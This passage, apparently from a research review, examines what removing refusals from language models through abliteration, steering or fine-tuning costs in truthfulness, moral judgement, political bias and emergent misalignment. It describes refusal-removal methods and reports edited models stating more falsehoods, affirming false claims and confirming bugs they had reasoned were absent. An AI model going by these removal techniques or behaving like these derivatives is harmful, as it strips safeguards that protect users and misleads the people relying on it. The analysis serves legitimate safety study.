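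In June 2026 the post's author edited the same original model again, this time using Arditi and colleagues' procedure to choose the direction. The author then tested all three models with the same software. MC1, the other score in the table, is the share of questions on which the model ranks the best true answer first.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | MC2 | MC1 | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
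| Original | 58.36% | 40.27% | 35 of 39 |
| Huihui-ai's derivative | 51.34% | 34.52% | 7 of 39 |
| Carefully selected direction | 52.20% | 35.25% | 0 of 39 |

Careful selection recovered 0.86 of the 7.02 points lost, or 12%. The author had predicted that the crude method caused about 75% of the loss. On MC1, the original model answered 329 questions correctly, the carefully edited model 288 and the crudely edited model 282, so careful selection recovered 6 of the 47 lost questions.

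The author's conclusion that most of the loss is intrinsic to abliterating this model may be too strong. The careful edit removed more refusals, and if removing more refusals causes a larger loss, the comparison understates the benefit of careful editing. The selection procedure also did not test for truthfulness, so "careful" here means only that the edit preserved behaviour on harmless prompts.

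### Twelve derivatives of one Gemma 4 model

Abliterlitics' comparison of public Gemma 4 12B derivatives is better evidence on how much the method matters, because it includes many more edited versions of the same model. The original model scored 62.2% on MC2 and complied with 21.0% of 400 harmful requests.

| Derivative, by maker | Harmful requests complied with | Change in MC2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
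| huihui-ai | 89.8% | −14.3 |
| TrevorJS | 85.8% | −4.6 |
| coder3101 | 81.0% | −6.3 |
| Ilya626, general version | 79.5% | −3.6 |
| jwest33 | 78.0% | −5.1 |
| llmfan46 | 76.3% | −6.2 |
| prithivMLmods | 72.5% | −4.2 |
| wangzhang | 68.8% | −3.1 |
| OpenYourMind | 67.0% | −17.2 |
| OBLITERATUS | 60.8% | −7.3 |
| heterodoxin | 45.8% | −2.0 |
| Ilya626, cybersecurity version | 23.8% | −1.6 |

Every derivative lost points, but the amounts vary widely. TrevorJS's complied almost as often as huihui-ai's but lost less than a third as much, so the loss from removing most of this model's refusals depends a good deal on the edit. The Qwen experiment covered a much narrower range of methods, comparing two ways of choosing a single direction. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, another LessWrong post, notes that Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the TruthfulQA loss by about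 40% with a refined direction.

There is some sign that removing more refusals lowers MC2 scores more. The rank correlation between compliance and MC2 loss is only about 0.40 across all 12 derivatives, but it is 0.82 without OpenYourMind's and OBLITERATUS's models, which also lost heavily on academic tests. The higher correlation is weak evidence because it depends on excluding two outliers after seeing the results, and the other ten models differ in method as well as compliance.

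KL divergence on harmless prompts, the usual check for damage, tracks the loss fairly well in this group (rank correlation about 0.83). But as with coding ability, a low KL does not rule out a loss. The careful Qwen edit lost 6.16 points with a KL of only 0.034, lower than any in the Gemma comparison.

### Less caution, different wording or more falsehoods

The Qwen comparison suggests that careful selection barely helped because refusal overlaps with caution about falsehood inside the model. The selection procedure protects behaviour on harmless prompts, but many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which resemble the requests that models learn to refuse. Arditi and colleagues had suggested something similar. When they asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original model rejected the premise, while the edited model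 conceded that there was no definitive proof but then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

Abliterated models don't always go along with a false premise. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it replied that there is none and gave evidence that the Earth is round.

A rival explanation is that the benchmark rewards cautious wording. For the question about juice fasts, the correct answer is that there is no scientific evidence that juice removes toxins, while the wrong answers state that it does. An edit that made a model less likely to produce disclaimers would lower its MC2 score even if the model never told a user that juice removes toxins. *What does abliteration actually cost* also raises the possibility that the edit makes a model more agreeable and so more likely to give popular answers.

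If the loss came only from wording, the derivative should not state more falsehoods when it writes its own answers. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* tests this. The post is not peer-reviewed, and LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. That rule concerns the writing rather than the data, but the results need independent replication.

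The study first reduced each question to one true and one false answer, because the longer lists contain clues. Turner and Kurzeja had shown that someone can reach about two-thirds accuracy on the multiple-choice test without seeing the questions, partly by picking the odd one out. For each of 790 questions, the study measured how much more probable the model found the true answer:

margin = (log-probability of the true answer per token) − (log-probability of the false answer per token)

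If the margin falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after the edit, the model still prefers the true answer, but less strongly. The study then had three of the models answer the questions in their own words. It counted an answer as false only if two judge models agreed that it asserted something untrue.

| Model | Average change in margin | Answers with a falsehood, original | Answers with a falsehood, edited |
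|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | −0.113 | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.082 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | −0.015 | 31.5% | 30.8% |

For Qwen, 115 answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance if the edit had no overall effect on truthfulness. Llama's smaller rise in false answers is also statistically significant. Gemma, preregistered as a control because its margin barely moved, showed no rise.

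This is good evidence that wording is not the whole explanation, at least for Qwen and Llama. When asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original Qwen model answered that the composer is unknown, while the edited version confidently named the wrong person. Similar invented details in otherwise correct answers account for much of the increase. This suggests that a loss of cautious wording can itself produce falsehoods, because a model that answers "nobody knows" less often will make more things up.

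Wording may play some part in the multiple-choice loss. The study controlled for the answers' length, word frequency and general fluency, which left Qwen's average change in margin at −0.120 and Llama's at −0.083, almost the same as before. But none of these controls measures whether an answer is cautious. A better check would compare the loss on true answers that contain a disclaimer with the loss on plain statements of fact.

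The judge models' labels agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.61), and both judges came from the same model family. Errors that affect the original and the derivative equally would leave the 12-point gap mostly unchanged. Longer answers could also explain part of the gap, because each added detail could be wrong. Each model had only one edited version, so another edit might do better or worse, as the Gemma 4 derivatives did.

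### Does the model still hold the truth internally?

The same study comes closest to testing honesty. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. If abliteration had erased knowledge, the probe should have become less accurate along with the answers. For Qwen, the probe's accuracy was 0.873 before the edit and 0.867 after it, a difference that chance could explain. But the model preferred the true answer on 49.9% of the 790 questions before the edit and 46.3% after it, a statistically significant drop of about 28 questions. Llama showed the same pattern.

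It seems more natural to say that the edit made the model less truthful and left the information in place than that the model knows the truth and says something else, which is how *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* interprets the result. A probe shows only that a classifier can extract the distinction between true and false from the activations, not that the model uses it when it answers. The original Qwen already had a probe accuracy of 0.873 and preferred the true answer only half of the time, so by the paper's standard it was also saying something other than what it knew on a large share of the questions. The edit widened that gap slightly.

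The post suggests that models may differ because the refusal direction overlaps with the truth direction in some of them. If the two have a cosine similarity of c, deleting the refusal direction leaves 1 − c² of the truth direction's squared length, by the formula used earlier for two kinds of refusal. If c were 0.3, 91% would remain. A probe could easily still work on the remainder, but answers that were already almost evenly balanced between truth and falsehood might tip towards the falsehood. The author knows of no measurement of this overlap.

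### Optimism in 21,600 stock calls

The questions in TruthfulQA resemble requests that a model might refuse, so removing refusals can be expected to have some effect on the answers. The stock predictions in Fafuła's study do not resemble such requests, and neither original model refused to make any of them, so a difference between an original model and its derivative is a side effect of removing refusals.

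Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read four analysts' briefs and the transcript of a debate between optimists and pessimists, all fixed in advance, and then predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming week. It also had to choose a time horizon, state its confidence from 0 to 1 and write one true sentence against its own decision, which Fafuła calls a confession. The four models made 21,600 predictions in total.

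Fafuła chose weekly stock movements because they are close to unpredictable. If no model can do much better than chance, a consistent difference between an original and its derivative reflects inclination rather than skill. A prediction that a stock will rise is neither true nor false when the model makes it, so the share of such predictions measures optimism, not truthfulness, honesty or calibration.

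| Change from original to derivative | Gemma 4 (95% interval) | Qwen3 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of up calls, points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Length of confession, words | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
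| Concessive words per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

Both derivatives were clearly more optimistic than their originals. The difference was positive in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family and appeared for both large and medium-sized companies. Each derivative received the same evidence as its original, so a rising market doesn't explain the difference. In weeks when the market fell, the share of up calls was still 9.0 points higher for the Gemma derivative than for its original, and 10.3 points higher for the Qwen derivative.

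This optimism did not come with better predictions. On large companies, the Gemma derivative's calls earned an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original model's calls stayed close to zero in both. Betting on rising prices more often would produce that pattern even without any skill at picking stocks.

General damage to the models is an unlikely cause. Every model produced correctly formatted answers every time, and the Qwen pair also scored the same on Fafuła's other checks of instruction-following. But the Gemma derivative was somewhat less specific. In 85% of cases it named a concrete price or level that would change its answer, compared with 95% for the original.

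Fafuła does not identify the mechanism. The refusal direction, which is computed by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, may also carry a general sense of danger, so deleting it might lead a model to give less weight to risks of any kind. Fafuła acknowledges that the edit could also have made the models more positive or agreeable in general. Asking whether each stock will fall, instead of rise, could separate optimism from a tendency to say yes. The study also lacks a control that deletes a random direction, although there is no obvious reason why random damage would push both families the same way.

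It is also unclear how widely the result applies. Both derivatives came from huihui-ai, whose edits lowered TruthfulQA scores by an unusually large amount, so a derivative by another maker might be less optimistic, or not optimistic at all. The study tested one role and one task, only in Polish, over a period when the main index of large Polish companies rose by 15.4%.

### Confidence, doubt and the preregistered predictions

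Fafuła had registered three predictions before collecting the main data, and the results confirmed only the one about optimism.

| Preregistered prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The derivative makes more up calls than the original | Confirmed in both families |
| The original more often states a confidence of 0.45 or below | Not confirmed; no model did so in more than 0.2% of its calls |
| The original uses more words of doubt in its confessions | Exploratory only, because Fafuła fixed the word list after the run |

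After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a higher confidence threshold of 0.60. The share of Gemma's calls at or below that threshold rose from 16% in the original to 30% in the derivative, the opposite of what he had predicted. Almost none of either Qwen model's calls fell that low.

Both derivatives used fewer uncertainty words, such as "risk" and "uncertain", but more concessions, such as "although" and "despite". When Fafuła counted the two groups together, the total rose slightly for Gemma and fell for Qwen, so the results don't consistently support the broader claim that abliteration removes expressions of doubt. Using fewer words of doubt also doesn't make a model dishonest, since the test doesn't establish how much doubt the model has.

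On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109 and Gemma's fell by 0.008. Gemma's change is tiny but too consistent to be chance. Fafuła argues that the difference in direction must come from the original models, because the same maker, huihui-ai, edited both. But huihui-ai hasn't published its procedure, so it may not have treated the two models in the same way.

Judging calibration requires comparing confidence with accuracy. According to Fafuła, all four models did about as well as a coin flip on this task. If about half of their calls were right, both Qwen models were overconfident, because nearly all of their stated confidences were above 0.60. The Qwen derivative's extra confidence would then have widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points, while the Gemma derivative's change in confidence would have narrowed it by less than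 one.

The Qwen derivative also chose the shortest horizon, one week, less often than its original did, about 55% of the time compared with about 95%. Both Gemma models chose one week almost every time. Some effects of an edit thus appear in one family and not in another, so it is risky to predict a derivative's behaviour from tests of a different model.

### Flattery, false claims and pressure to lie

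A model that has become more willing to commit itself might also agree too readily with users. Suiche tested this on five of the models whose refusals he suppressed while they ran. He gave them three kinds of claim that a careful model should not affirm: false facts, flattery that the model could not verify, and reports of software bugs that the code already guards against. He describes 16 items but gives scores out of 13.

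None of the unmodified models affirmed any of the claims. Of the modified models, both Qwen models also affirmed none, a GLM model affirmed one, Hy4 two and Inkling-Small five. With 13 items, one or two errors could easily be chance. Inkling-Small's five are harder to attribute to chance, and they covered all three kinds of claim. The test has no measure of confidence to compare with accuracy, so it does not test calibration, although Suiche calls it a calibration test. The false facts test truthfulness, and the flattery comes closer to testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

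Suiche regards a model's willingness to answer rather than refuse and its willingness to confirm rather than hedge as the same disposition. His own Qwen results count against a fixed link between the two, since the modified versions answered most harmful requests but affirmed nothing false. He also summarises a study by another practitioner, clearbluejar, of abliterated models that hunt for bugs. In their written reasoning, those models identified the protective code, but they then confirmed the bug anyway. This looks like saying something they held to be false, but it could equally be a failure to carry the reasoning through to the conclusion.

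None of these studies pressures a derivative to lie or looks for deliberate deception, so none tests honesty in the strict sense. A suitable experiment would first ask the original and the derivative neutral questions several times to establish what each treats as true. It would then give both models a reason to answer differently, such as a sales target or a user who wants a particular answer, and count how often each contradicts its earlier replies.

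The experiment would need to separate lies the model was told to tell from lies nobody requested. An original model may refuse when someone tells it to deceive a customer. A derivative that obeys has lost that refusal, as its maker intended. Only unrequested lies would show that removing refusals had also made the model less honest.

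## Tests of ethical judgement after refusal removal

A model that has lost its refusals, and perhaps some of its truthfulness, may still be able to tell right from wrong. Suppose a user asks for a letter that will trick an elderly relative out of her savings. If the model recognises harm, its activations distinguish this letter from an ordinary one. If it can judge the case, it answers "no" when someone asks whether sending the letter is acceptable. If its judgement affects its conduct, it declines, adds a warning or writes something safer. People who remove refusals intend to change only the model's conduct, but the edit could also damage its ability to recognise harm and judge it.

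### Forty-eight moral scenarios

Reblitz-Richardson tested moral recognition and judgement in three models before and after deleting the refusal direction from their weights. The recognition test used linear probes trained to identify moral content from the models' activations. In the judgement test, each model chose between fixed answers to 48 moral scenarios. The counts in the last column were calculated from the reported accuracies.

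| Model | Harmful requests refused | Probe accuracy | Judgement accuracy | Scenarios correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 36 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% → 0% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.875 → 0.812 | 42 → 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 47.5% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.75 → 0.604 | 36 → 29 |

OLMo-3 and Qwen stopped refusing but judged the scenarios about as well as before. The changes in their judgements were within the range that random edits of the same size produced.

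Reblitz-Richardson gives a second set of figures for OLMo-3, in which refusals of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero and the judgement scores were 0.73 and 0.75. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't specify which score came after the edit, but this hardly matters because the two differ by a single scenario.

After the refusal edit, Llama answered seven fewer scenarios correctly, a drop in accuracy of 0.146 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.25). Random edits of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.75, and those twice as large left it at 0.74. At half strength, the refusal edit already reduced Llama's correct answers by four, although the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. The loss of judgement therefore can't result from refusing less. More likely, Llama's refusal direction also carries moral content, which fits the earlier evidence that refusal in this model draws on moral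 knowledge broadly.

A test with 48 scenarios is too small to tell whether Qwen's drop of three is chance or a real decline of about six percentage points. A larger test of OLMo-3, with 120 questions, also found almost no change in judgement (74.2% before and 75.0% after). But it used the single-layer intervention that made the model refuse more often, so it doesn't show how the model judges without refusals.

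Forced-choice tests also measure only part of moral judgement. Each scenario states the moral question and the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to notice the problem itself, weigh competing considerations or explain its reasons. A modified model could score as well as the original and still give worse advice about a complicated family dispute.

The perfect probe scores don't rule out partial damage, because the task may be too easy to reveal it. Probes for moral content scored 100% at all 25 stages of OLMo-3's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined. Reblitz-Richardson also trained new probes after each edit, and a new probe can find moral information even if the edit has moved it. The scores do show that the edits did not erase the distinction between moral and neutral content.

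### Compliance, warnings and agent tasks

Reblitz-Richardson tested how the edit changed the models' behaviour by giving them borderline requests under four persona instructions. Compliance rose from 75% to 100% in OLMo-3, from 90% to 100% in Qwen and from 70% to 95% in Llama. OLMo-3 and Qwen therefore complied with every borderline request, although they judged moral scenarios roughly as before. Some of those requests may have deserved an answer, so full compliance doesn't prove that the models acted against their own judgement.

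Even before the edit, recognising a request's moral content did little to restrain OLMo-3. It complied 77% of the time when it recognised that content and 73% of the time when it didn't.

Recognition and judgement were barely connected either. Reblitz-Richardson compared the moral reading available in OLMo-3's activations with the judgement the model gave, using the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables in which 0 means no association. It was −0.19 after the first stage of training on example conversations and 0.05 in the finished model. OLMo-3 therefore had almost no link between moral knowledge and conduct that removing refusals could have broken.

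Unprompted warnings would be a sign that some concern about harm still affects a derivative's responses. The edited Gemma 3 in *Projected Abliteration*, for example, complied but kept its safety advice. Young's figures for eight public derivatives suggest that such warnings are fairly common, because at least 18% of their responses contained a refusal-like phrase, such as a late disclaimer, but the judge model did not classify them as refusals.

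These phrases are only a rough measure of warnings. A keyword list can't distinguish a specific warning from a stock disclaimer, or from a character in a story who says "I cannot". The modified models are also hard to compare with the originals, which refused most of the same requests. A fairer test would use risky but legitimate questions that both models answer, such as ones about combining medicines, and count how many answers mention the danger.

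Edits can also affect decisions in longer tasks. Fafuła's derivatives made more optimistic stock predictions, and the bug-hunting models that Suiche describes identified the protective code but reported a bug anyway. Neither task gave the model a chance to harm someone on its own initiative. A test of ethical conduct would need to include a harmful shortcut that nobody asked the model to take, such as deleting another user's files to free up disk space. A derivative might avoid the shortcut as often as the original model does, even if it would delete the files when told to.

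### Bias about Taiwan in two scripts

Removing refusals can leave a model's political bias largely in place. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared abliterated versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with their originals. Each model judged 22 pairs of statements, mostly about Taiwan's status, in English, Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China). Converting a sentence between the two scripts doesn't change its content, so a consistent model should give the same answer in both.

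In the pairs about sovereignty, one statement matched the constitutional position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the other gave Beijing's. Ko scored each pair as

score = P(yes to Taiwan's position) − P(yes to Beijing's position)

A model that answers yes to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.2 scores +0.7. The table shows the averages over the 16 sovereignty pairs.

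| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

The gap between the scripts hardly changed in Bolt (0.53 before the edit and 0.51 after) and went from 0.29 to 0.35 in Qwen. Poor comprehension of Simplified Chinese doesn't explain the gap, since all four models scored at least +0.92 in every script on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

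The edit did change Qwen's answers in other ways. Each model gave 27 answers to a few open questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The original refused 23 times, and the derivative never refused. In Traditional Chinese, the original was about as likely to affirm that the army had fired on civilians (0.57) as to affirm a denial of this (0.58), while the derivative clearly favoured the statement that the army had fired. But the derivative still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 to 0.98 depending on the script. A four-sentence system prompt stating Taiwan's position shifted its sovereignty scores much further than abliteration had, to between +0.93 and +0.97.

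Bolt became more likely to answer yes to opposing claims. In Traditional Chinese, the probability that it called Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, and the probability that it called Taiwan part of the People's Republic rose from 0.42 to 0.60 in one wording. A similar tendency to agree could account for some of the optimism in Fafuła's stock predictions. It could also distort a yes-or-no test of moral judgement unless the test pairs each statement with its opposite, as Ko's does.

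Removing refusals may not explain all of Qwen's shift. Both pairs were heavily compressed, and 89 of the 144 weight blocks that changed in Qwen had higher precision in the derivative than in the original. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, uses Taiwan's constitutional position as the reference point, so the sovereignty scores measure political stance rather than accuracy. The study doesn't test prejudice against social groups.

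### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning carries a risk that abliteration doesn't. A model trained on harmful examples can learn more than the task they contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that models trained to write insecure code, without telling the user that it was insecure, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In one of their control experiments, models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from those trained on insecure code. In another, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the broader misalignment didn't appear. This suggests that the misalignment comes less from harmful content than from examples in which the assistant betrays a user who wanted something else. An uncensoring dataset normally contains no such betrayal, because the user asks for the harmful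 content and gets it.

Later studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of task performance. If only very large models are affected, most uncensoring fine-tunes are probably unaffected, since the most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion parameters. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in all four of its models, including those that had behaved best beforehand, after training on each of three harmful datasets.

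Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies rely on a small set of questions, and that the results depend on those questions, the judge model and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The usual tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open-weight models and found that models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour could behave quite differently.

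Standard questions can miss misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three methods of reducing misalignment partly hid it instead, so that it appeared only in response to certain triggers, some of which were benign prompts.

### Refusal-free data and harmful data

One study, *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), does claim to have produced emergent misalignment by removing refusals. The researchers collected a model's refusals in one category and trained the model to make those responses less likely, without using any harmful answers. The table shows how often two models refused requests in four categories after the researchers targeted refusals in either cybersecurity or general safety.

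| Model and requests | Original | Cybersecurity targeted | General safety targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B, general safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B, bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Mistral 7B, toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, cybersecurity | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general safety | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, bias | 100% | 94.5% | 62% |
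| Qwen2.5 7B, toxicity | 100% | 100% | 71% |

Targeting general safety also removed many refusals in other categories, while targeting cybersecurity had a narrower effect. Mushtaq and colleagues call this spread emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. The bias test contained questions about religious groups, and a model that refuses fewer of them hasn't necessarily given prejudiced answers. A refusal mechanism shared across categories would produce the same pattern even if the model had not become malicious.

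Including refusals from the other categories in the training limited the spread, but unevenly. When the researchers targeted general safety this way, Mistral refused 69.5% of cybersecurity requests, slightly more than the original model, but only 56.5% of bias requests.

Training on harmful answers is a different intervention and can have its own side effects. Kumar (2024), in *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers and another on refusals of the same requests. The copy trained on harmful answers gave unsafe responses to 94% of 320 test requests. Kumar reports 59% for the original model, but the counts in the same table (131 unsafe and 189 safe) imply 41%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

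Kumar then asked all three models 1,000 trivia questions, first alone and then after a false statement about the answer.

| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, after a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1% | 49.2% |
| Trained on refusals | 55.5% | 44.4% |
| Trained on harmful answers | 52.1% | 29.1% |

The copy trained on harmful answers knew almost as much as the original but was much easier to mislead. Fine-tuning in general can't explain most of the drop, because the copy trained on refusals lost far less. The sample harmful answers Kumar prints begin by agreeing to the request, so the model may have learned to go along with whatever the prompt contained. That would make it more gullible rather than malicious. Kumar didn't test its moral judgement.

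None of these results shows emergent misalignment in an abliterated model or a typical uncensoring fine-tune. Abliteration involves no training examples, so the model has no harmful conduct to generalise from. Hartford trained on ordinary instructions with the refusals filtered out, and such data contains few examples of helping with harm and no obvious examples of betraying a user. Lermen and colleagues trained on compliance with harmful instructions, which is closer to Kumar's experiment. A broad change in character is therefore more plausible in models trained their way than in Hartford's. But a fair comparison would apply each method to the same original model and ask the resulting models the same open-ended questions.

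### The comparison with sociopaths

Andrew Yoon of CivAI has likened abliterated models to "sociopaths", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Abliteration.ai sells access to modified models, including a version of GLM-5.3, for security testing and other work that standard models refuse. In everyday use, a sociopath is someone who understands right and wrong but has no conscience and exploits others for personal gain.

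The part about understanding fits OLMo-3 and Qwen, which judged moral scenarios about as well after losing their refusals as before. It fits Llama less well, because its judgement got worse. The part about conscience is harder to apply. OLMo-3 recognised moral content before the edit, but this had almost no bearing on whether it complied, so the edit removed a trained response to harmful requests rather than a working conscience. Llama's refusals depended more on its moral knowledge, so "losing a conscience" describes its change better, but the edit left about half of those refusals in place.

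These tests provide no evidence that abliterated models exploit people for their own ends. The models did more of what users asked, including harmful things. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code are closer to that description, because they gave harmful responses to users who had asked for nothing harmful.

SC Media reports that Yoon also expects people to use abliterated models for harm. That prediction doesn't depend on the comparison, since a model that judges every moral scenario correctly but still writes a fraudulent letter could be just as useful to a fraudster. Abliteration.ai lets customers add their own moderation rules, but it does not yet robustly check their identities.

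## Releases meant to lift only some restrictions

Most makers of derivatives want to remove every refusal, but a few have tried to lift one kind of restriction and keep the others, usually by getting a Chinese model to discuss political topics it avoids. Checking whether this worked requires measuring both the targeted refusals, which should fall, and the other refusals, which should stay at the original model's level. Makers nearly always report the first measurement, but not always the second.

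A model or service can end up with only some restrictions in four ways:

- **Selective training or steering.** The developer changes the model so that one kind of refusal goes and the others remain.
- **An outside filter.** The developer removes refusals in general, and separate software then blocks some requests.
- **Removal and rebuilding.** The developer removes all refusals and then trains some back in.
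- **An untested claim.** The developer names a restriction that should remain, but no published result shows whether it does.

Only selective training or steering removes some of a model's restrictions and keeps the others. A filter can make a service look just as selective from outside, but the underlying model lacks the restrictions that the filter enforces.

### Opening the topics that DeepSeek R1 avoids

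R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On subjects that China censors, it tended to give Communist Party messaging instead of an answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The American AI search company Perplexity trained a derivative, R1 1776, to remove this behaviour. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages for the retraining.

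In its model card for *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it aimed to preserve R1's reasoning ability. It tested the modified model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using people and judge models to rate how often the model evaded them or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity also reports that the model matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning. It reports no test of whether the model still refused harmful requests, so its evidence doesn't show whether the removal was selective.

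Microsoft tested R1 1776 while promoting a rival derivative of R1, MAI-DS-R1. In a company blog post, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues report that R1 1776 responded to 99.1% of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages, and MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3%. They say MAI-DS-R1's rate was 2.2 times R1's, which implies that R1 responded to about 45%. R1's blocking was therefore far from complete, even on prompts chosen because it blocks those topics.

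A judge model scored how relevant each response was, and Microsoft's rival derivative, *MAI-DS-R1*, scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 lost points for templated answers that were factual but sometimes irrelevant. The MAI-DS-R1 model card also reports that R1 1776 did significantly worse on a test of mathematics in Chinese, which conflicts with Perplexity's claim that the retraining did not affect core reasoning. Both findings come from a competitor, though the one on blocked topics supports Perplexity's main claim.

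Microsoft also wanted its own derivative, MAI-DS-R1, to refuse more harmful requests than R1 did. Microsoft trained it on about 350,000 examples concerning blocked topics and 110,000 safety examples. On 320 harmful requests, a classifier found harmful content less than half as often in MAI-DS-R1's responses as in those of either R1 or R1 1776. In the blog post's sample responses, R1 and R1 1776 both supplied material on fraud and car theft, with disclaimers, and tried to reproduce copyrighted lyrics. MAI-DS-R1 declined all three requests, although it offered some general information about car theft.

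These samples also show a problem with using R1 to study selective removal. If the original model already complied with many harmful requests, a derivative had few harm refusals to preserve. Microsoft added new harm refusals more than it kept R1's.

The result is still informative because refusals added by training can spread to other topics. When Kasliwal and colleagues trained models to refuse one kind of harm, refusals rose in every other category they tested. Microsoft's safety examples could have brought back political refusals in the same way, but the model answered nearly all of the political prompts. This is probably because Microsoft trained on both safety and political examples, so the training penalised any spread into political topics. Mushtaq and colleagues likewise limited the spread of an edit by including refusals from other categories in the training data. Both results suggest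 that changing only some refusals depends on training with examples of the behaviour to keep as well as the behaviour to change.

Microsoft's test doesn't measure over-refusal, which training on 110,000 safety examples could easily have increased. No outside group has published a test that confirms the harm results and covers both parts of the claim.

### Censorship that returned in a compressed copy

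Researchers without a competing product tested a smaller version of R1 1776. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program that searches for topics a model won't discuss, so that an audit isn't limited to the topics its designers thought of. The program works in three steps:

1. It begins the model's reply for it, in words that lead the model to list sensitive topics, and uses each topic found to search for related ones.
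2. It discards duplicates.
3. It has the model write six requests about each remaining topic and then answer them. A topic counts as refused if the model declines at least half the time.

On a model whose safety training data are public, the program found 83% of the 36 topics the developers had trained the model to refuse.

Rager and colleagues tested a version of R1 1776 that has 70 billion parameters and builds on Meta's Llama 3.3. The full-size version has 671 billion. At its original precision, the smaller model showed no return of censorship, but a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight refused political topics in line with Chinese Communist Party positions. Perplexity had found no censorship when it tested the model on its own fixed set of questions.

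Rounding is one possible explanation. Suppose a weight was 0.312 in DeepSeek's model and Perplexity's training raised it to 0.318. If compression rounds to the nearest 0.02, both become 0.32 and the training's effect on that weight disappears. Compression would have to undo many such changes at once to bring refusals back, which is more plausible if the training made small adjustments across the whole network. In that case, the training had suppressed the political refusals without erasing whatever produced them. Perplexity's page lists 12 compressed versions of the full-size model, so whether compression brings refusals back matters to users. However, a result from the 70-billion model may not apply to those versions.

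In the same study, every model compared, including the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, refused topics such as cybersecurity, human trafficking, harassment and fraud. Perplexity's training doesn't seem to have removed all of the smaller model's refusals of harmful requests. But the measure is coarse, because a model that went from refusing all six requests on a topic to refusing three would still count as refusing it. The smaller model's harm refusals may also come from Meta's training of Llama, in which case they are little evidence about the full-size R1 1776, which supplied the fraud material in Microsoft's example.

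### Steering away political refusals in Qwen

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) of the company Multiverse Computing tried to remove Qwen models' refusals on Chinese politics while keeping their refusals of harmful requests. They measured both kinds of refusal on the same model. Their method adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't strictly produce a derivative model, but it does test whether the two kinds of refusal can be separated inside a model.

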